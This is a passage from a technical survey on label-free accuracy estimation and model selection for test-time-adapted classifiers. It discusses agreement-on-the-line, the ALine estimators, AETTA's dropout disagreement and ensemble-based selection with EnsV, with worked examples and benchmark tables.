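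The linear trend can also fail when the class means move in a new direction. Miller and colleagues prove that if this direction is random, the deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for inputs with $d$ dimensions, because a random direction in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any classifier fixed beforehand. The theorem assumes that the classifier does not depend on the shift. An adapted model does depend on it, since adaptation uses the target data, so the theorem gives no reason to expect adapted models to stay on the line.

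### Agreement on the same line

Fitting the accuracy line requires target labels, but measuring how often two models agree does not. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted how often each pair of neural networks agreed on target data against how often it agreed on source data, again on a probit scale. Whenever accuracy followed a line, agreement followed almost the same line, and where accuracy was scattered, so was agreement.

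| Source and target | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | $R^2$ for accuracy | $R^2$ for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to fog | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a new collection | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2, a new collection | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images to later years | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam, animals at new camera locations | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
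| Camelyon17, a new hospital | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Among the shifts with strong lines, the slopes differed by a statistically significant amount only on CIFAR-10.2.

This pattern differs from the generalization disagreement equality, under which disagreement equals error for models from one training procedure. Here the two networks can have different architectures, and their agreement can be far from the accuracy of either. Accuracy and agreement only need to change in the same way between source and target, which doesn't require calibration. However, the match between the lines is an empirical observation, and the Gaussian proof covers only accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement lines of random forests and other classical models differed from their accuracy lines.

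Before trusting source validation, a user can plot how often pairs of candidates agree on source data against how often they agree on target data. If the points are scattered, the candidates' source accuracies are probably poor predictors of their target accuracies.

### Estimating accuracy with ALine

Baek and colleagues used the pattern to build two estimators, ALine-S and ALine-D. Both need labelled source data, unlabelled target data and several models. Suppose three models agree as follows, with probit values in brackets.

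| Pair | Agreement on source (%) | Agreement on target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 | 93.3 (1.5) | 81.1 (0.88) |
| Models 1 and 3 | 88.5 (1.2) | 76.1 (0.71) |
| Models 2 and 3 | 84.1 (1.0) | 68.1 (0.47) |

The user fits a line to the three pairs of probit values by least squares, which gives a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of -0.3. ALine-S then applies this line to each model's source accuracy. Model 1 has a source accuracy of 91.9 percent, which is a probit value of 1.4. The line gives $0.8 \times 1.4 - 0.3 = 0.82$, which converts back to an estimated target accuracy of 79.4 percent.

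ALine-D also uses how far each pair lies from the line. Let $u_i$ be the unknown probit value of model $i$'s target accuracy and $v_i$ the known value for its source accuracy. Let $t_{ij}$ and $s_{ij}$ be the probit values of the pair's agreement on target and source data. If accuracy and agreement lie on the same line, then

$$\frac{u_i + u_j}{2} = t_{ij} + m\left(\frac{v_i + v_j}{2} - s_{ij}\right).$$

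Models 2 and 3 have source accuracies of 90.3 and 86.4 percent, so their values of $v$ are 1.3 and 1.1. The right-hand side is 0.76 for models 1 and 2, 0.75 for models 1 and 3, and 0.63 for models 2 and 3. Solving the three equations gives $u_1 = 0.88$, $u_2 = 0.64$ and $u_3 = 0.62$. With more than three models, there are more equations than unknowns, and the user solves them by least squares.

| Model | Source accuracy (%) | ALine-S estimate (%) | ALine-D estimate (%) |
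|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.9 | 79.4 | 81.1 |
| 2 | 90.3 | 77.0 | 73.9 |
| 3 | 86.4 | 71.9 | 73.2 |

ALine-S estimates each model's target accuracy by applying the same function to its source accuracy. If the slope is positive, this function is increasing, so ALine-S ranks the models in the same order as source accuracy. ALine-D can change the order, and here it nearly reverses models 2 and 3.

Baek and colleagues found that ALine-D's estimation error was 1.5 points on the fog images and 1.3 on the satellite images. It was about 5 points on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where the linear trends were weak. Average thresholded confidence had an error of about 12 points on both of those datasets.

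The models can all come from a single training run. Baek and colleagues saved one network at intervals during training, applied ALine-D to the snapshots, and estimated their accuracy to within 2.2 points on a new version of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2. This is encouraging for a pool of adapted models, which are also closely related.

### What adaptation does to the lines

In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether adapted models follow the lines. They used nine shifts: the three corruption benchmarks at the highest severity, new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ImageNet-R, Camelyon17, iWildCam and the satellite images. They ran seven adaptation methods on more than 40 network architectures. The methods included recomputing normalisation statistics, TENT, SHOT, SAR and ETA, which is EATA without its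 penalty for changing important weights.

After each update on a target batch, the adapted model predicted labels for one batch of source images and one of target images. Its accuracy and its agreement with other models were therefore measured over the whole stream, not just at the end.

Adaptation made weak linear trends much stronger. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, TENT raised $R^2$ to about 1 for both accuracy and agreement, from 0.18 for one and 0.39 for the other. On Camelyon17, TENT raised $R^2$ from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. Where the trends were already strong, as on ImageNetV2 and the satellite images, they stayed strong even when adaptation lowered accuracy.

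Kim and colleagues looked to the Gaussian model for an explanation. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier, so they compared the source and target features that enter this layer. For each class, they computed the cosine similarity between the source and target means, which is 1 when the means point in the same direction, and between the source and target covariances.

| Networks on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | Similarity of means | Similarity of covariances | Predicted slope | Fitted slope |
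|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.69 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Recomputed statistics | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TENT | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

After adaptation the shift was close to a pure change of scale, and $\alpha/\gamma$ predicted the slope well. This is good evidence but not proof, because the theorem is about classifiers that share one set of features, and each of these networks has its own. For the networks to share a line, $\alpha/\gamma$ must also be similar across them. With TENT, its standard deviation across architectures was 0.07.

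On ImageNet images corrupted with shot noise, adapted networks still lost about 40 points of accuracy between source and target, yet their source and target accuracies lay close to a line. The lines therefore did not become strong simply because the shift disappeared.

### Better estimates after adaptation

ALine's estimates became more accurate as the linear trends grew stronger. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, its error fell from 10.76 points for unadapted models to 2.34 after TENT. The table gives errors in points for whole datasets. "Plain agreement" means using the agreement rate itself as the accuracy estimate.

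| Target data | ALine-D, unadapted | ALine-D, after TENT | Plain agreement, after TENT | Thresholded confidence, after TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5.87 | 0.77 | 1.79 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 7.22 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 6.60 |
| ImageNet-C | 5.95 | 4.57 | 7.48 | 5.98 |
| Camelyon17 | 13.46 | 2.27 | 6.49 | 3.00 |
| iWildCam | 2.82 | 2.96 | 3.55 | 5.44 |

The gains were large on the two CIFAR sets and Camelyon17, modest on ImageNet-C and absent on iWildCam. Recomputing the normalisation statistics without further training didn't help on ImageNet-C, where ALine-D was still off by 6.1 points. A simpler estimate, which subtracts the drop in average confidence from the source accuracy, was off by only 2.6 points there.

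Given the Camelyon17 result, a hospital that adapts its models may get much better estimates from the agreement score in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues. That score relies on the same lines, and it ranked unadapted models on Camelyon17 in nearly the wrong order.

### Choosing settings by source accuracy

Kim and colleagues then used the lines to select models. They varied one TENT setting at a time and picked the candidate with the highest source accuracy. The settings were the learning rate, batch size, number of adaptation steps and architecture, plus the training checkpoint on CIFAR-10-C. The table shows the selection regret in points, averaged over these settings.

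| Target data | Source accuracy | Information maximisation | MixVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.36 | 0.85 | 4.23 |
| ImageNet-C | 4.0 | 1.05 | 8.77 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.34 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.62 | 23.52 | 7.98 |

For Camelyon17, the individual regrets printed beside the 0.62 figure have a mean of 0.84, a difference too small to matter. Source accuracy was the only one of these criteria that never failed badly. On Camelyon17, selecting the learning rate by information maximisation lost 46 points, compared with 1.1 for source accuracy.

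ImageNet-C is the exception. Selecting the learning rate by source accuracy gave a regret of 9.70 points there, compared with 1.49 for information maximisation, and selecting the batch size gave 5.61 points, compared with 0.99. Kim and colleagues report that models adapted with very small learning rates, such as $10^{-5}$, did not follow the linear trend. Source validation tends to favour the models that changed least, so it probably chose one of these. The regret for the learning rate was also high with other adaptation methods, at 6.67 points with ETA and 6.21 with SAR.

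The test was also easier than a user's real choice in two ways. First, users have to set the learning rate, batch size and number of steps together, which gives them more ways to choose a bad model. Second, the pools held only adapted models. The unadapted model is an extreme case of a tiny learning rate. It has high source accuracy but doesn't fall on the adapted models' line, so adding it to the pool could make source accuracy a much worse guide to target performance. A user might instead compare the unadapted model with the chosen candidate by another criterion.

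A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee that the best candidates are ranked correctly. For a different score, Yu and colleagues show a case with an $R^2$ of 0.91 but a rank correlation of only 0.48, because a few very poor models widened the range of the data. Pools of adapted models often contain such outliers. Kim and colleagues tried learning rates up to 0.5 on the CIFAR sets, and a collapsed model can raise $R^2$ without helping anyone choose among the good models.

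### Choosing between methods

Each adaptation method has its own line, so users can't rank candidates from different methods by source accuracy alone. Suppose the lines are fitted to probit-transformed accuracies, and one method's line has slope 0.8 and intercept -0.1. If that method's best candidate has 93.3 percent source accuracy, its estimated target accuracy is 86.4 percent. Another method's best candidate has 95.5 percent source accuracy, but its line has slope 0.9 and intercept -0.6, so its estimated target accuracy is 82.4 percent. The first candidate is the better choice despite its lower source accuracy.

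Kim and colleagues run each method with several settings, keep the candidate with the best source accuracy, and estimate that candidate's target accuracy with ALine, using the method's own agreement line. They then choose the method with the highest estimate. When they tested five methods on CIFAR-10-C, the estimated ranking matched the true one.

This test used conditions in which ALine is most accurate. On ImageNet-C, its estimates were off by about 4 points or more, which could easily reverse the ranking of two methods of similar quality. Choosing the worse of two similar methods would lose little accuracy, but the loss would be larger if ALine overestimated a weak method and underestimated a strong one.

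### Where the lines stay weak

The strongest results come from networks with batch normalisation. Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, use layer normalisation, which rescales each input separately and stores no statistics from training. The adaptation method SAR strengthened the linear trends for vision transformers on ImageNet-C, but less consistently than other methods did for batch-normalised networks. Kim and colleagues suggest that in a batch-normalised network, most of the effect of a distribution shift is in the stored statistics, where adaptation can easily remove it, while in other networks the effect is spread across all the parameters.

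Methods that leave the features unchanged also strengthen the linear trends less. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier, gave an $R^2$ of 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement, compared with 0.99 for both after recomputing the normalisation statistics. The low value for agreement is the more serious problem because ALine fits its line to agreement.

All of this requires source data, but the amount can be small. On the CIFAR sets, ALine's errors with 5 percent of the source data were close to its errors with 50 percent. On ImageNet-C, Camelyon17 and iWildCam, ALine beat the rival estimators with 1 percent.

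### Large pretrained models

Foundation models are large networks that developers train on broad data and then fine-tune for particular tasks. Fine-tuned copies of one foundation model stay close to each other, so they may make the same mistakes on target data. They would then agree too often, and ALine would overestimate their accuracy.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports this problem and a partial remedy. In its experiments, new final layers were trained on top of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Copies that differed only in the order of their training data or in which examples they used agreed too often on the target. When each copy's final layer started from different random weights, the agreement line matched the accuracy line. On CIFAR-10-C, ALine-D's estimates were off by 15 percent of the true accuracy with random starting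 weights and by 37 percent when only the data order differed.

Language models gave better results. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 fell on the same line for both accuracy and agreement, although the base models had been trained on different text. On questions about Amazon reviews, ALine-D's estimates were off by 3.6 percent, compared with 24 percent for average thresholded confidence. Agreement did not reliably predict the accuracy of pretrained models without fine-tuning.

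These models were fine-tuned on labelled source data rather than adapted on a target stream, and none of the seven methods Kim and colleagues tested tunes prompts, whereas many newer methods for CLIP do. Adapted candidates may therefore still share mistakes. However, Kim and colleagues found strong agreement lines even when they varied only TENT's learning rate, batch size or number of steps, which supports ALine. A user who has several source models with different starting weights can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by adapting all of them.

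### Shortcuts that stop working

A model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the source data but not in the target. Better use of the shortcut raises source accuracy and lowers target accuracy, so the line relating the two can flatten or slope downwards. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong training labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

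Strong linear trends may be common in benchmarks partly because few benchmarks contain harmful shifts of this kind. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a dataset reliably tests whether models depend on shortcuts. Under those conditions a strong positive trend should not appear, yet most leading benchmarks show one. When a shortcut fails in the target data, source accuracy therefore probably predicts target accuracy less well than the benchmark results suggest.

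Plotting agreement can help show when accuracy does not follow a linear trend. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), accuracy under a shortcut traced a moon-shaped curve, and agreement traced a similar curve above it. A user who saw the bend in the agreement plot could reject the method, but fitting a line anyway would probably overestimate target accuracy.

The warning can fail when the shortcut affects only part of the target. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard target sets and found groups of related examples on which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy, even though the two accuracies rose together on the full set. Some of these groups contained more than half of the target examples. In such cases, picking the candidate with the best source accuracy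 can raise average accuracy while making predictions worse for a particular group of patients.

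## Disagreement within a single adapted model

A hospital with one trained model and no source data can use neither the linear trends nor twin models. Lee and colleagues designed AETTA for this situation. It compares the adapted model with altered copies of itself.

### How AETTA estimates accuracy

When a batch of 64 images arrives, the current adapted model predicts a class for each image. The user then runs the batch through the model ten more times with dropout, which sets a different random selection of units to zero each time. The disagreement rate $D$ is the share of these 640 dropout predictions that differ from the model's ordinary prediction for the same image. The model updates on the batch only after these predictions are made.

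Lee and colleagues prove that the expected value of $D$ equals the expected error under two assumptions. The first, dropout independence, is that the adapted model and its dropout copies behave like independent draws from one training procedure. The second, calibration, is the same condition on vote shares as in the generalization disagreement equality, and the proof is almost the same.

Dropout independence is doubtful, because the copies share all their weights and probably many of their mistakes. The dropout rate also changes $D$, and the theorem gives no rule for choosing it. With no dropout, the copies are identical, so the estimated accuracy is 100 percent. Lee and colleagues used a rate of 0.4 for data with 10 classes, 0.3 for 100 classes and 0.2 for 1,000 classes.

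### Correcting for collapse

Calibration often gets worse during adaptation. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the calibration error of a model adapted with TENT tripled over a stream of CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, as the model became overconfident. In a collapsed model, nearly all the dropout copies predict the same class, so their disagreement $D$ is close to zero and the estimated accuracy is close to 100 percent.

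AETTA therefore multiplies $D$ by a penalty for uneven predictions. Let $\bar{p}$ be the model's average class probabilities over the batch and the ten dropout passes, and let $C$ be the number of classes. The estimate is

$$\text{estimated error} = \left(\frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log C}\right)^{-3} D.$$

If the average prediction covers all classes equally, the entropy ratio is 1 and the estimate equals $D$. As the predictions concentrate on one class, the ratio falls towards 0 and the multiplier grows.

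The table shows two example batches with ten classes. In the healthy batch, the average prediction gives 12 percent to each of five classes and 8 percent to each of the others. In the collapsing batch, it gives 82 percent to one class and 2 percent to each of the other nine.

| | Healthy batch | Collapsing batch |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout predictions that changed | 160 of 640 | 32 of 640 |
| Disagreement rate $D$ | 25% | 5% |
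| Estimated accuracy without the correction | 75% | 95% |
| Entropy ratio | 0.991 | 0.376 |
| Multiplier | 1.03 | 18.7 |
| Estimated accuracy with the correction | 74.3% | 6.3% |

If the classes are equally common and the collapsing model puts nine tenths of the images in one class, it can classify at most a fifth of them correctly. The corrected estimate is therefore much closer to the truth, but it is sensitive to small changes in $D$ because the multiplier magnifies them. With a disagreement rate of 2 percent instead of 5, the estimated accuracy would be 62.5 percent.

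The problem is even worse when the model collapses completely. If it gives one class a probability of 0.99 for every image, the multiplier is about 26,000. One changed prediction out of 640 then raises the estimated error far above 100 percent, while no changes give an estimated error of zero. Lee and colleagues smooth the estimates over successive batches, which reduces these jumps.

A second theorem motivates the correction but doesn't lead to this formula. It assumes that when the overconfident class gets a vote share $q$, it is the true class in only a fraction $aq$ of cases, while for every other class the fraction is $bq$, with $a \leq 1 \leq b$. Then

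$$\text{expected error} = b\,\mathbb{E}[D] - \int_0^1 (b-a)\,q(1-q)\,p(q)\,dq,$$

where $p(q)$ is the density of the overconfident class's vote share. AETTA drops the integral, which can't be computed without labels, and replaces $b$ with the power of the entropy ratio.

The integral can be large. Suppose one of ten equally common classes gets 95 percent of the votes on every image. That class accounts for 10 percent of the images, so $a = 0.10/0.95 = 0.105$. The other nine classes share the remaining 5 percent of the votes and account for 90 percent of the images, so $b = 0.90/0.05 = 18$. The disagreement rate is 9.7 percent, and multiplying it by $b$ gives 175 percent. Subtracting the integral, which is 85 percent, gives the true error of 90 percent.

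Lee and colleagues chose the exponent of 3 empirically. They compared exponents from 0 to 5 on a CIFAR-100-C stream, using its labels, and then used 3 everywhere. The estimates were often poor with an exponent of 0, which means no correction, and changed little once the exponent was large enough.

### Targets with unbalanced classes

The correction treats uneven predictions as a sign of failure, so it can underestimate accuracy when the target classes really are uneven. In the earlier example, one of ten classes makes up 91 percent of the images and each of the others 1 percent. A perfect, confident model has an entropy ratio of 0.217 on these images, which gives a multiplier of 97. If dropout changes 1 percent of its predictions, AETTA estimates its accuracy at 2.5 percent.

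A user who selected a model by this estimate could make a very bad choice. In that example, the model that predicts all ten classes equally often is right on at most 19 percent of the images. With a multiplier of 1 and a disagreement rate of 20 percent, its estimated accuracy is 80 percent.

Since AETTA computes the entropy on each batch, a stream sorted by class causes the same problem even when the classes are balanced overall. Small batches can also cause it when there are many classes. A batch of 64 images contains at most 64 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a confident and stable model has a multiplier of at least 4.6, however accurate it is. Users who roughly know the expected class proportions could divide by the entropy of those proportions instead of $\log C$.

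### How close the estimates came

Lee and colleagues tested AETTA on the three corruption benchmarks, at severity 5 only, with a ResNet-18 and batches of 64. They adapted the model with six methods: TENT, EATA, SAR, CoTTA, RoTTA and SoTTA. CoTTA averages predictions over altered images and randomly restores some of the original weights. RoTTA keeps a class-balanced memory of recent images, and SoTTA learns only from confident predictions.

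The AETTA paper compared its method with four other estimators. Source validation used 1,000 labelled source images. Average confidence included a fixed adjustment for overconfidence. A third estimator measured how often the model's predictions agreed before and after its latest update. Adversarial agreement altered the images to flip the source model's uncertain predictions, then measured how often the source model still agreed with the adapted model.

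The table gives the estimation error in points, averaged over the six methods. In the "separate" rows the model adapted to each corruption on its own, and in the "continual" rows it adapted to all fifteen in sequence.

| Target data | Source validation | Average confidence | Successive versions | Adversarial agreement | AETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, separate | 17.66 | 6.37 | 18.52 | 21.83 | 5.05 |
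| CIFAR-100-C, separate | 29.96 | 25.40 | 44.94 | 19.91 | 8.63 |
| ImageNet-C, separate | 28.69 | 21.73 | 65.35 | 15.45 | 9.55 |
| CIFAR-10-C, continual | 14.04 | 15.27 | 23.87 | 20.45 | 6.00 |
| CIFAR-100-C, continual | 22.32 | 40.71 | 54.41 | 17.16 | 5.74 |
| ImageNet-C, continual | 26.15 | 19.71 | 66.93 | 15.18 | 9.24 |

AETTA had the lowest average error in every row. Lee and colleagues report an advantage of 19.8 points over the average of all four rivals, including the very poor ones. Over the best rival in each row, the advantage averages 7.3 points.

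Some of AETTA's remaining error is unavoidable, because the experiment compared each estimate with the accuracy on a single batch. If a model's long-run accuracy is 80 percent, its accuracy on a batch of 64 images will differ from that by about 4 points on average, by chance. AETTA's error on CIFAR-10-C was therefore close to the lowest that an estimate of long-run accuracy could achieve.

Source validation usually overestimated performance, except when the adaptation had failed. Its error also varied widely between methods. On CIFAR-100-C with separate corruptions, the error was 10.7 points for EATA and 44.6 for CoTTA. Differences this large could easily cause two methods to be ranked in the wrong order.

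### Why successive versions agree too much

A single update with a small learning rate barely changes a model, so its predictions before and after the update are nearly the same. If they agree on every image, the estimated accuracy is 100 percent and the estimation error equals the model's true error rate. That is roughly what happened on ImageNet-C, where the models were wrong on about two thirds of the images.

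Selecting models by this estimator would favour the smallest learning rate, because the unadapted model always agrees with itself and so would get a perfect score.

Using separately trained networks removed most of the error. On the continual CIFAR-100-C stream, Lee and colleagues found that disagreement between such networks gave an average error of 8.17 points, compared with 54.41 for successive versions of a single model and 5.74 for AETTA. Most of the difference from AETTA came from TENT, where the error was 14.5 points and the result varied a lot between runs.

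The separate networks adapted with EATA did not all collapse to the same class, which was the worry about twins. EATA's accuracy had fallen to a few percent, yet the estimate from these networks was off by only 4.1 points, so they must have disagreed on most images.

### Where AETTA did worse

AETTA's averages hide some poor results. The table shows cases in which source validation came closer to the true accuracy.

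| Target data and method | Source validation | AETTA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C, separate, EATA | 10.71 | 20.15 |
| CIFAR-100-C, continual, EATA | 1.68 | 4.18 |
| ImageNet-C, separate, RoTTA | 10.28 | 14.82 |
| ImageNet-C, separate, SoTTA | 16.00 | 17.40 |
| ImageNet-C, continual, SoTTA | 14.28 | 19.22 |
| ImageNet-C, separate, RoTTA with a ResNet-50 | 12.28 | 28.28 |
| ImageNet-C, separate, SoTTA with a ResNet-50 | 19.28 | 36.90 |

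Labelled source images directly reveal failures like that of EATA on CIFAR-100-C, where the adapted model had lost much of its accuracy. Source validation's good results with RoTTA and SoTTA may be partly luck. Both methods maintain running normalisation statistics from the target stream, which lower source accuracy and can cancel some of the usual overestimate of target accuracy. The effect was erratic, and with RoTTA on CIFAR-10-C, source validation was off by 5 points for zoom blur and by 36 points for brightness changes, normally one of the easiest corruptions.

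AETTA may also have trouble with methods that make a model resistant to weight changes, such as SAR and SoTTA, because this resistance could lower dropout disagreement without improving accuracy. The evidence is mixed. With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C, AETTA's error was 6.4 points for SAR, about the same as for TENT, but 17.4 points for SoTTA.

### Using the estimate to reset a model

Lee and colleagues also used AETTA to decide when to reset the model to its source weights during a continual stream. They reset it if the last five accuracy estimates were lower than the five before them, or if an estimate fell below 20 percent. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with never resetting.

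| Adaptation method | Reset after every batch | Reset when the corruption changes | Reset by AETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | +33.6 | +38.9 | +36.8 |
| EATA | +51.3 | +22.2 | +48.6 |
| SAR | -7.0 | -3.3 | -5.7 |
| CoTTA | +1.7 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| RoTTA | -22.6 | -7.6 | -6.0 |
| SoTTA | -26.4 | +0.7 | -5.0 |
| Average | +5.1 | +8.7 | +11.7 |

The average gain of 11.7 points exceeded even the gain from resetting whenever the corruption changed, which requires knowing when the changes happen. SAR's own entropy rule gained only 3.7 points on average and did not improve EATA.

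Nearly all of AETTA's gain came from TENT and EATA, which had failed on this stream. SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA each lost 5 or 6 points because resetting discarded useful adaptation. The reset rule has no margin for noise, and a harder corruption can trigger it by lowering the accuracy of a model that is still working properly. Newer schemes such as *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also choose how much of the model to reset.

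These experiments tested accuracy estimation and resetting with each method's published settings, so they did not test whether AETTA can choose among hyperparameters. Choosing different hyperparameters might have been a better remedy than resetting for EATA, whose learning rate on the CIFAR sets was twenty times SAR's. A user could also run AETTA on the unadapted model and reset only if its estimated accuracy is higher than the adapted model's, which would take another eleven passes through the network per batch.

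### Later alternatives to AETTA

Nam and colleagues argue that dropout makes poor copies of the model because it can switch off units that carry the content of an image. Their method, SICL, instead adds noise to the mean and spread of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly changes the image's style. SICL estimates the probability that a prediction is right as the share of altered versions that keep it. It then applies a weight that lowers this estimate to allow for collapse.

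On CIFAR-10-C, the altered features preserved their distance from the class centre much better than dropout features did. Across the experiments, SICL's calibration error was on average 13 points lower than that of conventional calibration methods. These results are good evidence that the type of disturbance matters. However, calibrating individual predictions is a different task from estimating a candidate's accuracy, and a model can make the same mistake in every style.

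Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, object that AETTA relies on calibration and gives no guarantee against false alarms. Their own monitor raises an alarm when the model's average error so far exceeds the source error by more than a set tolerance. It treats a prediction as suspect if its uncertainty is above a threshold, and uses the bound

$$\text{target error} \geq \text{share of suspect target predictions} - \text{share of source predictions that are suspect but right}.$$

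If 60 percent of target predictions are suspect, and 10 percent of source predictions are suspect but correct, the target error is at least 50 percent. This bound holds if the share of predictions that are suspect but correct is no higher on the target than on the source, apart from an allowance for errors that the threshold misses. That condition only requires uncertainty to separate correct from incorrect predictions reasonably well, but checking it requires target labels.

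The monitor detected a TENT model that had collapsed to a single class. It resets the threshold for each adapted model on labelled source data, where a collapsed model's mistakes are visible. Schirmer and colleagues used 1,000 source examples, and 100 worked almost as well, but the monitor can't run without any source data.

Some newer adaptation methods use agreement in training. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (2025) trains the model on agreement between its predictions with and without dropout, along with right-or-wrong feedback on a few predictions. *MIRA* (2026) adds noise to the final classifier and uses the resulting predictions to define and weight its training objective. High agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy after such training, just as low entropy is after TENT.

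### Two precisions of one language model

In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (November 2026) tested whether quantization, a different way of disturbing the weights, reveals errors in language models. Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. They had an 8-bit copy of a small model answer 8,398 multiple-choice questions, then gave the same questions to a copy with fewer bits per weight. Their best disagreement score was the probability that the second copy gave to answers other than the first copy's choice.

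The table shows how well each score detected wrong answers on the half of the questions kept for testing. The measure is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Disagreement after reordering the answer options | 0.732 | 0.809 |

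Disagreement between precisions was no better than entropy, which needs no second pass. On the smaller model, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.83, so they mostly contained the same information. Random noise in the weights worked about as well as rounding. Reordering the options helped more, and the disagreement it produced had a correlation of only 0.47 with entropy.

The smaller model's results also show that a disagreement rate can match the error rate by accident. The 8-bit copy was wrong on 50.5 percent of the questions. The 6-bit copy changed 15.8 percent of its answers, the 4-bit copy 50.6 percent and the 3-bit copy 74.3 percent. The 4-bit rate nearly equals the error rate, but the 4-bit copy's disagreement score was barely better than guessing at identifying wrong answers, at 0.55. AETTA's disagreement rate could similarly depend on the dropout rate.

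Khan and T did not adapt these models, and they ranked answers within one model, whereas selection compares whole models. Still, their result raises the question of how much dropout in AETTA adds beyond the model's confidence. Lee and colleagues applied the entropy correction to dropout disagreement but not to average confidence, so their comparison doesn't separate the benefit of dropout from that of the correction. Correcting average confidence the same way would take only one pass per batch instead of eleven.

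## Agreement with an ensemble of the candidates

AETTA compares an adapted model with altered copies of itself, which probably share many of its mistakes. A user with a pool of candidates already has more varied predictions for the same target inputs. Ensemble criteria combine the candidates' predictions into one reference prediction per input, treat it as the label, and pick the candidate that matches it most often.

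### How EnsV works

The simplest criterion of this kind is EnsV, from Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. Hu also led the work on MixVal. The user runs all $m$ candidates on the target inputs and averages their class probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k} f_k(x).$$

The class with the highest average probability becomes the stand-in label $\tilde{y}(x)$. Each candidate's score is the share of the $N$ target inputs on which it predicts that class:

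$$S(f_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_k(x_i) = \tilde{y}(x_i)].$$

EnsV needs no source data, no extra training and no hyperparameters of its own. But on a stream, every candidate has to process every batch until the user chooses one.

### What the guarantee covers

The log loss of a prediction $p$ is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses:

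$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_k p_{k,y}\right) \leq \frac{1}{m}\sum_k \left(-\log p_{k,y}\right).$$

Averaging both sides of the inequality over the target inputs shows that the ensemble's log loss is no higher than the average candidate's, and therefore no higher than the worst candidate's. This holds under any shift. Hu and colleagues state a strict inequality for every input, but the two sides are equal when all the candidates give the true class the same probability.

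The EnsV paper concludes that the method is certified to avoid the worst candidate. The proof doesn't establish this, because it covers only the ensemble's log loss, not the ensemble's accuracy or the candidate that EnsV selects.

An ensemble can have a lower log loss than any of its members and still be less accurate than all of them. Suppose five candidates sort images into two classes. Each gives the true class a probability of 0.01 on a different fifth of the images and 0.51 on the rest, so each is right on 80 percent of the images. The average probability of the true class is 0.41 on every image, so the ensemble is always wrong. Its log loss is 0.89, compared with 1.46 for each candidate.

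A majority vote would have been right on every image here, by four to one. Voting also has a weak guarantee. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *When are ensembles really effective?* that a majority vote's error is at most twice the average error of its members, and that some ensembles reach this limit.

The difference between log loss and accuracy also appears in practice. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) averaged dropout copies of a network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin lesions. As they added copies, log loss fell steadily. Accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and fell on the others, and overall accuracy showed no clear trend.

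For the chosen candidate, we can derive a bound from the reference's error. Let $r$ be the reference, $f_{\hat{k}}$ the candidate closest to it and $f_{k^*}$ the most accurate candidate. Then

$$R_T(f_{\hat{k}}) \leq R_T(r) + \epsilon_T(f_{\hat{k}}, r) \leq R_T(r) + \epsilon_T(f_{k^*}, r) \leq R_T(f_{k^*}) + 2R_T(r).$$

The middle step holds because no candidate disagrees with the reference less than $f_{\hat{k}}$ does. The other two use the earlier inequalities for pairs of models. The selection regret is therefore at most twice the reference's error. If the reference is wrong on 5 percent of the inputs, the regret is at most 10 percentage points. If it is wrong on half of them, the bound is useless. Without labels, the user can't tell which case applies.

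### Two pools of five candidates

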